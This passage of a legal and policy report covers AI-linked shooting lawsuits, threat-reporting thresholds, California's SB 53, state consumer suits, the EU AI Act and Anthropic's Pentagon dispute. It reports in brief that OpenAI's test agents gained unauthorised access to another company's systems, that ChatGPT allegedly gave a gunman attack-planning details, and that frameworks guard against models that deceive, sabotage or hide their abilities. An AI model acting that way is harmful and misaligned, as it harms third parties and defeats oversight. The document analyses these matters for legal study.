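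### The lawsuits and the duty to warn

Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court in San Francisco in April, and 30 people who had been at the school followed on 2 September. Eby blamed the second group of suits on OpenAI's decision to walk away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province and the local school board sued on 21 September to recover public costs, including policing, health care and a replacement school. By November there were 41 suits.

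American law does not usually require anyone to protect strangers from a third person. The plaintiffs rely on an exception from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student had told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and he later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. California's legislature later limited therapists' liability to cases involving a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim.

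Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the attacker. On 18 November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss all the suits. It replied that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist (McIntyre, 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). It also argued that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games.

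OpenAI is right about licences, but this does little to decide the question, because the *Tarasoff* court relied on the therapist's relationship with the patient and on how foreseeable the harm was. The lack of a named victim may be a bigger problem for the plaintiffs. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), the same court found no duty to warn the police or local parents about a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood. The First Amendment argument applies better to the claims about what ChatGPT wrote than to the claim that OpenAI should have called the police.

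The province also alleges that OpenAI publicly undertook to detect and refer threats and then did so carelessly, according to Sharma (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, a close reading of the complaint. This claim does not depend on comparing ChatGPT to a therapist, because OpenAI's own referral practice would create the legal duty. Sharma notes that the province may have to show that the authorities or the public relied on OpenAI's undertaking. That could be hard if the police in British Columbia had never heard of it. The claim also raises the problem discussed in the section on *Raine*, that a company may be safer in court if it promises less.

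According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI's lawyers say ChatGPT refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. Those figures help OpenAI against the charge that its product encouraged her, but are less helpful on the duty to warn because they suggest the company's systems may have had a lot of warning.

A Florida lawsuit tests the same duty on different facts. A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025, and one victim's widow sued OpenAI in May 2026. State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information about guns, ammunition, and the time and place that would maximise victims, according to Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. Florida's attorney general has also opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI.

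In the lawsuit over the Florida State University (FSU) shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). The widow suing the company replies that it cannot use the First Amendment to shield its conduct (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). OpenAI would find it harder to claim ignorance about Tumbler Ridge, where its staff had read the shooter's conversations. If courts impose a duty only on companies that know about a threat, companies will be better protected if they never review conversations.

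No court appears to have decided by early December whether OpenAI had a duty to warn in either dispute.

### Why a lower threshold produces mostly false reports

Real attackers are very rare among what O'Leary calls "hundreds of millions of users", so even a tiny error rate produces many mistaken reports. This is a problem with having OpenAI report more people, which seems the obvious response after an attack.

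All figures in this example are invented. A chatbot has 500 million users, of whom 500, or one in a million, are planning a deadly attack. The company can choose among three thresholds for reporting users to the police. At a lower threshold, it reports more of the planners but also more of the other users, such as novelists, gamers and people who are angry or ill but not dangerous.

| Threshold | Planners reported | Others reported | Share of reports that are correct |
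|---|---|---|---|
| Strict: catches 30% of planners and reports 1 in 500,000 others | 150 | 1,000 | 13% |
| Looser: catches 60% and reports 1 in 50,000 others | 300 | 10,000 | 3% |
| Very loose: catches 90% and reports 1 in 5,000 others | 450 | 100,000 | 0.4% |

The last column comes from Bayes' rule. If *p* is the share of users who are planners, *s* the share of planners the company reports and *f* the share of other users it reports, then the share of reports that are correct is *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Because *p* is so small, even a very small *f* can make most reports wrong. Under the looser threshold, the company reports only 0.002 percent of other users, but 97 percent of its reports are wrong.

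The number of mistaken reports for each additional planner also rises as the threshold loosens. Moving from the strict threshold to the looser one adds 150 planners and 9,000 other people, or 60 mistaken reports per planner. Loosening it again adds another 150 planners, with 600 mistaken reports for each.

Whether 60 is too many depends on what the police do with a report. Sixty phone calls seem justified by another chance to stop a massacre, but sixty visits by armed officers could do serious harm, particularly to people in a mental health crisis. OpenAI has said that too many referrals could distress young people if officers arrived unannounced. Even a report that leads to no visit gives the police a private conversation, which they may keep for years. If users learn that this happens often, some people who most need to talk about violent thoughts may stop doing so.

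The police can reduce the errors by checking reports against what they already know. Suppose that half of the planners in the example have a police record of violence or seized weapons, and that 5 percent of the wrongly reported users do too. Under the looser threshold, a check would leave 150 planners and 500 others, so 23 percent of the remaining cases would be real. It would also drop the other 150 planners. This favours a fairly low threshold for reports to a small specialist unit and a much higher one for sending officers to someone's door. Such a check might have caught a user like Van Rootselaar.

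### Company, statute or regulator

A company can change its threshold quickly, as OpenAI did, and it has the conversations it needs to test a new one. But it also weighs its reputation and legal costs, and people outside the company cannot check how it balances them against the risk to the public. Its threshold also applies only to its own product, and another provider may have a different threshold or none. According to OpenAI's lawyers, Van Rootselaar said she disliked ChatGPT's newer updates and would use another AI model, and her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90 percent.

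A statute would cover every provider, and legislators would have to defend it in public. It could protect companies that report in good faith and give people a remedy if a report about them was reckless. American law already requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material, though it does not require them to search for it. A rule for threats is harder to write, because an illegal image is itself evidence of a crime, while a company reading a violent conversation has to predict whether the user will act on it. If legislators punished missed threats but not mistaken reports, companies would report almost everything. If they ordered American companies to search conversations for threats, defendants could argue that the companies were acting for the police and needed a warrant.

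A regulator could demand the figures that OpenAI has not given ministers, compare providers, and adjust the threshold as it learned which reports had helped. It would face political pressure after every attack, so it would need enough independence to raise the threshold as well as lower it. A statute should probably create a duty to report and limit what the police may do with reports, while a regulator sets the threshold. Canada's proposed Digital Safety Commission might be that regulator. Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, founder of the advocacy group AI Governance and Safety Canada, told The Canadian Press that the bill's effectiveness depends on how the details are worked out.

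## Laws that hold developers to their own published promises: California

OpenAI changed its threshold for calling the police without saying when, and no law required it to say. California now prohibits such undisclosed changes for one kind of company rule, the safety framework. Since 1 January 2026, it has required the largest developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and give reasons for any material change.

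### What SB 53 requires

The law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53. Its author, State Senator Scott Wiener, also wrote SB 1047, a tougher bill that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed the year before. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records late changes that made SB 53 milder by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and adding an exception for statements made in good faith.

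The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of the duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

SB 53 covers only catastrophic risk, defined as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. OpenAI's rules on suicidal users and on reporting threats to the police therefore fall largely outside the law, however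 many people they affect.

A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing its approach to ten subjects. The statute specifies the subjects but leaves nearly everything else to the company.

| Subject | What the statute fixes | What the company chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses thresholds | Where the thresholds lie and which tests it runs |
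| Safeguards | The framework must describe how the company applies them and reviews whether they are adequate | Which safeguards it uses, and whether a missing one stops a release |
| Outside assessors | The framework must describe the company's approach to using them | Whom it invites and how much they see |
| Amendments | The company must review the framework yearly, and publish any material change with a justification within 30 days | What to change, and in which direction |
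| Uses of each new model | The company must publish the intended uses and any general restrictions | Which uses to intend and which to restrict |

A developer must comply with the current version of its framework, including any amendments it has made, which makes this a case of dynamic incorporation. It may not ignore a rule that is still on its website, but it can change the rule without official approval. The statute does not require the justification for a change to be a good one. A developer can therefore rewrite an inconvenient rule, release the model, and justify the change up to 30 days after making it.

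The transparency report requirement, in the last row of the table, brings usage policies under the law. Every frontier developer, large or not, must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must list, among other things, the model's intended uses and the restrictions that generally apply to it. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. Companies already published much of this in their system cards, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a system card can satisfy the requirement. The statute does not require a company to enforce the restrictions it lists.

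California's Business and Professions Code section 22757.12 also forbids a frontier developer from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless statement can still break the law.

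The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code § 22757.15* (2025) penalizes large frontier developers for any of the following: failing to publish a required document, making a forbidden statement, failing to report a serious incident, or failing to comply with their own framework. Only the attorney general can sue for these penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. For a company that only just qualifies as large, that maximum is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The section sets no penalty for smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish transparency reports and avoid misleading statements.

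Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Outsiders checking compliance may therefore see only part of the text.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation came about five weeks after the law took effect, when OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card* describes it as the first model the company treated as "High capability" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, "activating the associated safeguards". OpenAI did this without definitive evidence that the model reached that level.

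The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing a model without some of the safeguards in OpenAI's own framework. According to Fortune (2026), the framework requires special protections for models with high cybersecurity risk, in case they deceive people, sabotage safety research or hide their abilities.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. In its view, the protections are necessary only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report released with the model. The company told Fortune that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, that its internal experts agreed, and that it was confident it had complied with SB 53.

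The Midas Project doubted both parts of this answer. It argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already done very well on tests of autonomous work, and that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation. The office does not appear to have since brought a case under SB 53 over the release.

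If the case did reach a court, the good-faith exception would protect OpenAI only against the charge of making misleading statements. A judge could excuse OpenAI for sincerely saying that it had complied with the framework and still penalise it for breaching the separate duty to comply. But courts are reluctant to impose penalties under a rule that a defendant could reasonably have read another way, which would favour OpenAI even though it wrote the rule.

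If OpenAI's clarification added a condition to the framework, rather than explaining what the framework had always meant, it was arguably a material modification, and OpenAI had 30 days to publish a revised framework with a justification. Companies have an obvious reason to call their changes clarifications, which carry no such duty, and the statute provides no way to settle the question short of a suit by the attorney general. A reader without access to OpenAI's drafts might understandably side with the Midas Project, since OpenAI offered its narrower reading only when it already had a model that depended on that reading to comply.

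In July, there was a security incident involving models that OpenAI was testing internally. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought one of the models had apparently reached "Critical", the highest cybersecurity level in OpenAI's framework. At that level, the framework requires safeguards before development can continue, so it would have restricted research as well as releases. The founder of the Midas Project read the text the same way.

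### The older law of deceptive practices

Officials could act on broken company promises long before SB 53. American consumer law forbids deceptive practices, which are materially misleading statements to consumers. In 1998 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused GeoCities, which hosted personal web pages, of misleading its members about what it did with their personal information. The FTC compared the company's statements with its conduct, so it did not need a statute that told GeoCities what to promise. It has brought many privacy cases in the same way since.

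The states have similar laws. California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. To prove that a practice is fraudulent, the attorney general must show that it was likely to deceive the public, but doesn't have to show that the company intended to deceive anyone.

This law is probably stricter about ambiguous claims than SB 53 is. Under the FTC's 1983 policy on deception, a seller whose claim has two reasonable meanings, one of them false, is liable for the false one. But the law has two gaps for safety promises. Courts dismiss very general boasts, such as a claim to take safety seriously, as sales talk that no reasonable person relies on. And a company that made a promise sincerely and later abandoned it may not have misled anyone when it made the promise. SB 53 closes the second gap for frameworks, because a large developer must comply with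 its framework whether or not any consumer read it.

### The states' suits against OpenAI

Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI, on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) begins by citing the company's web page on parental controls and responding, "Not so."

Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Each filed in its own courts, but the states share lawyers and their complaints contain long identical passages, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. The states mainly allege that OpenAI claimed, particularly to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. The alleged harms are similar to those in the private injury suits and include encouraging suicide and violence, giving dangerous medical advice and reinforcing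 delusions.

The states rely on a wide range of company statements, many far less formal than a safety framework. They cite OpenAI's claims that ChatGPT is trustworthy and reliable, its nonprofit status, and the age ratings of 12+ and 13+ that it gave its app. They also cite a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research, which they say it did not keep. The age ratings are the easiest to connect to consumers, since a parent might well check them before letting a child install the app. The states may struggle to show that the computing pledge was material to parents, since few chose ChatGPT because of how OpenAI divided its computing power.

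The states' legal claims vary somewhat. KVSH's *Hilgers Files Suit Against ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Nebraska is suing under its Consumer Protection Act, its Uniform Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a newer law on the design of online services for children. Montana adds claims under its privacy law. Iowa, which has no equivalent of SB 53, includes a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, so it is using general law to address the kind of risk that SB 53 covers.

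OpenAI answered that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). It also said it wanted policies that apply to the whole industry instead of one company. Texas has since filed its own consumer protection suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

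### California's suit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, after AI agents the company was testing gained unauthorised access to another company's systems. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. The state calls these assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies".

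That allegation sounds like a claim under SB 53, but the complaint's caption instead cites the Unfair Competition Law and the civil code's provision on public nuisances, which are conditions that interfere with the rights of a whole community. California could still invoke SB 53 through the Unfair Competition Law, under which a business practice that breaks another statute is "unlawful". The phrase "internal policies" may also cover much more than the published framework.

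The attorney general has practical reasons to prefer the older laws. Under them, he can seek an injunction and ask that OpenAI be made to remove the danger, whereas the penalty section of SB 53 allows only monetary penalties. The Unfair Competition Law also has no good-faith exception like the one in SB 53. Its penalties are up to $2,500 per violation, but courts can count each misleading communication separately, and 400 violations are enough to match the SB 53 maximum for one. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson on that basis in a case about surgical mesh.

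The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports the attorney general's claim that the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. Officials need a company's internal records to check whether it kept the promises in its published framework.

Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued five developers under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, and seeks only an injunction. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property, but California's Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting its resources to counter the practice it is challenging.

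The nonprofits rely heavily on the companies' warnings. They quote Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, putting the chance that AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent, and they cite the company's share registration document on the scale of possible harm. California says OpenAI reassured people too much, while the nonprofits treat candour about danger as evidence that the companies should stop. A developer could reasonably conclude that it is safest to say little about how safe or dangerous its products are.

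### Whether the law rewards weak promises

SB 53 requires large developers to publish something, which makes it harder for them to stay silent. The main objection is that the law may still reward vague rules, as lawsuits such as *Raine* do. The Midas Project, for example, could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules because OpenAI had defined a High level and attached safeguards to it.

Anthropic made the most prominent change to a published policy in the law's first months. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company had promised since 2023 not to train more capable models unless adequate safeguards were ready. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that unilateral promise. Anthropic argued that stopping on its own would do little good if its competitors carried on. The new version turned many firm commitments into public goals but also added regular reports on risk.

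The objection fits the timing of the February change, but it fits the legal position less well. In December 2025 Anthropic had published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and it described the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. If the law treats the two documents separately, the February change did little to reduce Anthropic's risk of penalties for breaking its framework, and competition explains the change better than SB 53 does.

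The division is worrying because a company can put its ambitious promises in one document and its enforceable ones in another. A court may not accept the division, though. The statute defines a framework by its contents, as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, so a judge could disregard a document's title. Either way, the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to both documents.

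OpenAI's reading of its Preparedness Framework is the other notable example, and it fits the objection better. OpenAI narrowed a specific safeguard, or at least declined to read it broadly, when a broad reading would have put the company in breach. It might have done the same without SB 53 to avoid delaying a release. The law did not stop a developer from weakening its rules in either example, but neither example shows that the law caused the weakening.

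The law does discourage developers from weakening some of their promises. A developer that deletes a material safeguard from its framework must publish a justification, which journalists, customers and competitors can criticize. In August 2026, OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California to strengthen it, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. The company requested that the law "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted by Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. A company that expects strict scrutiny has good reason to want its rivals to face it too, and common minimum safeguards would reduce the advantage of promising less.

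New York nearly adopted such a minimum. In June 2025, its legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which included a clause barring developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A court could have applied that standard regardless of what was in the developer's own document. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December on condition of amendments that removed the clause and brought the Act close to SB 53.

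The amended Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, where California usually allows 15 days, and the maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. The Act also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. But as in California, each developer will decide how much risk its framework allows.

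## Provider terms that decide legal duties: the EU AI Act

California's SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it has published. Under the European Union's AI Act, a company's description of its own product helps determine whether the company faces the strictest duties in the first place.

Those duties cover "high-risk" AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. The others are intended for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, law enforcement and employment. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and markets it under its own name. An employer that uses the system is a "deployer" and has fewer duties.

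Companies do not have to meet the high-risk duties yet. The duties for Annex III uses were due to start in August 2026, but the technical standards and the national authorities were late. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council (2026) adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. By October only one of the standards, on quality management, had been published, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated that month.

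### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Whether a system falls under Annex III depends on its intended purpose, which Article 3 defines as the use the provider intends, as stated in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documentation. Article 3 separately defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

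Foreseeable misuse matters mainly for systems that are already high-risk, whose providers must plan for it and warn deployers about it. If a system's intended purpose falls outside the high-risk categories, its provider has no such duty, even if it can easily foresee that some customers will use the system to choose between job applicants. California's product liability law is stricter on this point, because a maker may be liable for a foreseeable use that it forbade.

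### When the customer becomes the provider

Under *Article 25* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, a customer can become the provider of a high-risk system by putting its own name on one, substantially modifying one, or changing the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The last of these expressly covers general-purpose systems such as chat assistants. It requires no technical change, as Schnurr (2026) points out in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which are members of CERRE, supported the series that includes the paper.

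The original provider then stops being the provider of that particular system, but it must help the new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. It owes none of this help if it has made clear, for example in its terms, that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one.

The Omnibus described the required help in more detail, but it also added the duty to cooperate to the wording of the exemption, which in the 2024 text mentioned only the duty to hand over documentation. The drafting is careless because the exemption disapplies the whole paragraph. Read literally, it removes even the sentence that relieves the original provider of its role, so a company that forbade high-risk use would remain responsible for it. Legislators can hardly have intended this, since they described the exemption as one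 from cooperation and documentation.

Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component of it to agree in writing on the information and access the supplier will give. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that parliamentary officials provisionally agreed in March 2026 to extend the cooperation duties to providers of general-purpose models. The final text of the Article 25 paragraph covers suppliers of AI models and has no exemption for a supplier that prohibits that use of its component.

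### Usage policies as required documents

Article 53 applies to general-purpose AI models, which other companies can build into many different products. Its duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since 2 August 2026. A model's provider must keep the technical documentation listed in Annex XI for the authorities and give a shorter set, listed in Annex XII, to companies that build on the model. Both sets must include the model's acceptable use policies. Free and open-source models are exempt from these documentation requirements unless they pose systemic risks.

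A usage policy is thus part of a file that the law requires, but the company still decides what to prohibit. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models let a company exclude the entire EU market. If a company does so clearly and a customer still builds the model into a product for that market, the Commission treats the customer as the model's provider.

Many companies document their models by following the EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. They use its documentation form to provide a link to their usage policy, a copy of it, or a statement that none exists. The form does not cover how they enforce the policy. The code's copyright rules are stricter. Signatories promise to prohibit infringing uses in their policies and must also adopt technical safeguards against infringing output.

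### A tool for screening job applicants

Suppose a supplier sells a general-purpose assistant whose terms forbid its use for employment decisions, and its advertising and documentation are consistent with the ban. A software firm builds a recruitment tool on the assistant anyway and sells it to employers. The tool sends the assistant a job description and a batch of CVs with a standard prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons.

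The software firm has changed the assistant's intended purpose, so it is the provider of a high-risk system. If it had built its own system directly on the supplier's model, it would have been the provider from the start, with the same duties. The firm must manage risks, test the tool on suitable data, document it, keep logs, write instructions for employers, make human oversight possible, and ensure that the tool is accurate and secure. It also certifies the tool itself, because among Annex III systems only biometric ones may need an outside assessor.

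Meeting the Act's duties is a lot of work for a small firm. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to turn these duties into a checklist of 94 requirements and 488 questions for providers of AI recruitment tools. One question asks which features of a candidate the provider assumes will predict job performance. The firm can partly answer it by removing items from CVs and seeing how the scores change, but if the model is closed, the firm cannot examine how the model produces those scores.

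The employer must follow the firm's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the tool, and tell applicants that it is using the tool. If the employer rejects an applicant based on the tool's output, the applicant can ask for an explanation of the tool's role in the decision.

The supplier must still document its model and give the firm the information in Annex XII, including the policy that forbids the firm's product. Because it bans this use, it does not have to help the firm certify the tool. Article 25 also requires a written agreement about such help, which the supplier can hardly sign for a use it prohibits. The firm therefore seems unable to comply fully unless the supplier makes an exception. The firm is also in breach of contract and could lose its access at any time, so it would do better to find a supplier that permits use in recruitment.

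### Permissive policies and bans on paper

The European Commission addressed weaker bans in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026). The guidelines will not be binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, a compliance software company.

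The draft treats high-risk uses as intended if the provider presents its system as broadly useful and does not consistently exclude them, particularly if they are feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote the forbidden use. Providers must describe any limits "clearly, concretely, and coherently" in all their materials.

The result for the screening tool depends on what the supplier has written and how it markets the assistant.

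| Supplier's position on recruitment | Is the general assistant itself high-risk? | Must the supplier help the software firm? |
|---|---|---|
| Forbids it in all materials | No | No, apart from the unclear duty to sign an agreement |
| Permits it | Yes | Yes |
| Forbids it in the terms but advertises it | Yes | Probably |
| Forbids it in all materials but never enforces the ban | Probably not | Probably not |

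In all four cases the software firm is the provider of the screening tool, if it sells the tool under its own name. Under a permissive policy, the supplier also becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It would have to meet the high-risk requirements for its assistant and for every Annex III use that its materials do not rule out. A supplier that offered only a model, with no assistant, would avoid these duties because the high-risk rules apply to systems. It would still have to give the software firm the Annex XII documentation and enter into a written agreement with it.

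The law firm DLA Piper (2026) reads the draft as presuming that broadly marketed systems are high-risk. It warns that this presumption may be hard to rebut, since many providers advertise their products for recruitment and other Annex III uses. The policies of the largest developers might not be enough to rebut it. Anthropic and OpenAI both allow AI in hiring subject to human review, whereas the draft asks providers to exclude the use. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, human review has no effect under the draft on whether a system is high-risk. If the Commission keeps this approach, both companies may have to either ban recruitment uses outright or accept high-risk duties for their general assistants.

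The hardest case is a ban that nobody enforces. Suppose the supplier's materials all exclude recruitment, but its servers receive thousands of CVs a day with requests to rank them, and it does nothing. The definition of intended purpose refers to what the provider has communicated, and the draft tests whether the provider's materials are consistent, but neither mentions enforcement. An authority could search for contrary "statements", such as emails in which support staff helped a customer improve its ranking prompt. If it found none, the ban would probably protect the supplier. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) describes it as unsettled whether authorities may look beyond a provider's stated intention to how people use a system. The draft lets authorities compare a provider's terms with its marketing, but it does not clearly let them compare the terms with customers' conduct.

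EU legislators took a stricter approach to AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited providers from marketing a system that foreseeably and reproducibly makes such images, whatever purpose the provider states, unless the system has adequate safeguards to prevent them. The recitals to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) name usage restrictions as one possible safeguard, alongside technical measures such as filters and training the model to refuse. The safeguards must demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood, so a usage restriction that the provider does not enforce would not be enough.

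### Whether providers can contract out of regulation

The best reason to let providers define a product's purpose is that they know what they tested it for. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) explains that the concept of intended purpose comes from EU product safety law and limits a provider's responsibility to applications it can reasonably foresee. Whether a screening tool treats applicants fairly depends partly on the prompt, the scoring method, the languages of the CVs and the jobs on offer. The software firm chooses these, so it is better placed than the supplier to test the result. A duty to help every customer would also let a firm demand documents and testing access from a supplier whose contract it had broken.

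The screening tool remains high-risk despite the clause in the provider's terms, and someone must still answer for it, so critics overstate the clause's effect when they say it lets a provider escape regulation. But the clause can leave all the high-risk duties with a company that lacks the information to meet them. As Punzi and colleagues note, the documentation that a model's provider must give its customers is only part of what it prepares for the authorities, and the code of practice does little to close the gap. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body for AI, may publish model contract terms to help, but it had not done so when they wrote in November 2026. If the software firm cannot explain a ranking, the employer cannot explain it either, and the rejected applicant has no contract with anyone in the chain.

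The duties could also fall on an employer that has never built software. Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general assistant for all its staff. Its recruiters still rank candidates themselves, but some use the assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills. It is unclear whether this changes the assistant's purpose. If it does, and the supplier's terms exclude employment uses, the recruiters' use makes the employer the provider of a high-risk system. An assistant that plans and acts on its own makes the problem worse, because it might take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned.

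*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) uses the principles of control, foreseeability, benefit and capability to examine how the Act divides duties among companies. For the screening tool, control favours placing the main duties on the software firm. The other three principles also give the supplier some responsibility, at least if it can see that customers are ranking applicants, earns money from their requests and understands the model better than they do.

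The exemption is therefore reasonable for a supplier that tries to enforce its ban, but hard to defend for one that knowingly profits from the forbidden use. Legislators could limit it to providers that take reasonable steps against breaches, much as they did for sexual images. They would then have to accept some monitoring of customers' prompts, which in this example contain applicants' personal data. They could not expect the same of a developer whose model runs on other people's computers. The EU's Digital Services Act already regulates how online platforms apply their own terms, but the AI Act has no general equivalent for usage policies. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could at least settle how clearly a provider must exclude a use before it may refuse to help.

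## A government that refused a supplier's usage policy: Anthropic and the Pentagon

Under the EU AI Act, a supplier can avoid some legal duties by forbidding a use of its product. In the United States, the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, treated two of Anthropic's prohibitions as a threat to national security. In March 2026, the department excluded the company from its supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts, and by the end of September it had won in one and lost in the other.

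### The terms the Pentagon first accepted

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since November 2024 through Palantir, a company that sells data software to the military, according to the *Anthropic vs DoW preliminary injunction ruling*. In March 2025 the Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists the terms of the Pentagon's usage policy among the undisputed facts. The policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but it always prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare".

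These prohibitions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude Gov and had no technical way to stop a forbidden use.

The department did not at first regard the terms as dangerous. While those terms were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with the company. National Review's *No, the D.C. Circuit Did Not Give Trump a Victory over Anthropic* notes that the government had accepted the terms when it acquired the product.

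### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the department and its contractors "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two exclusions.

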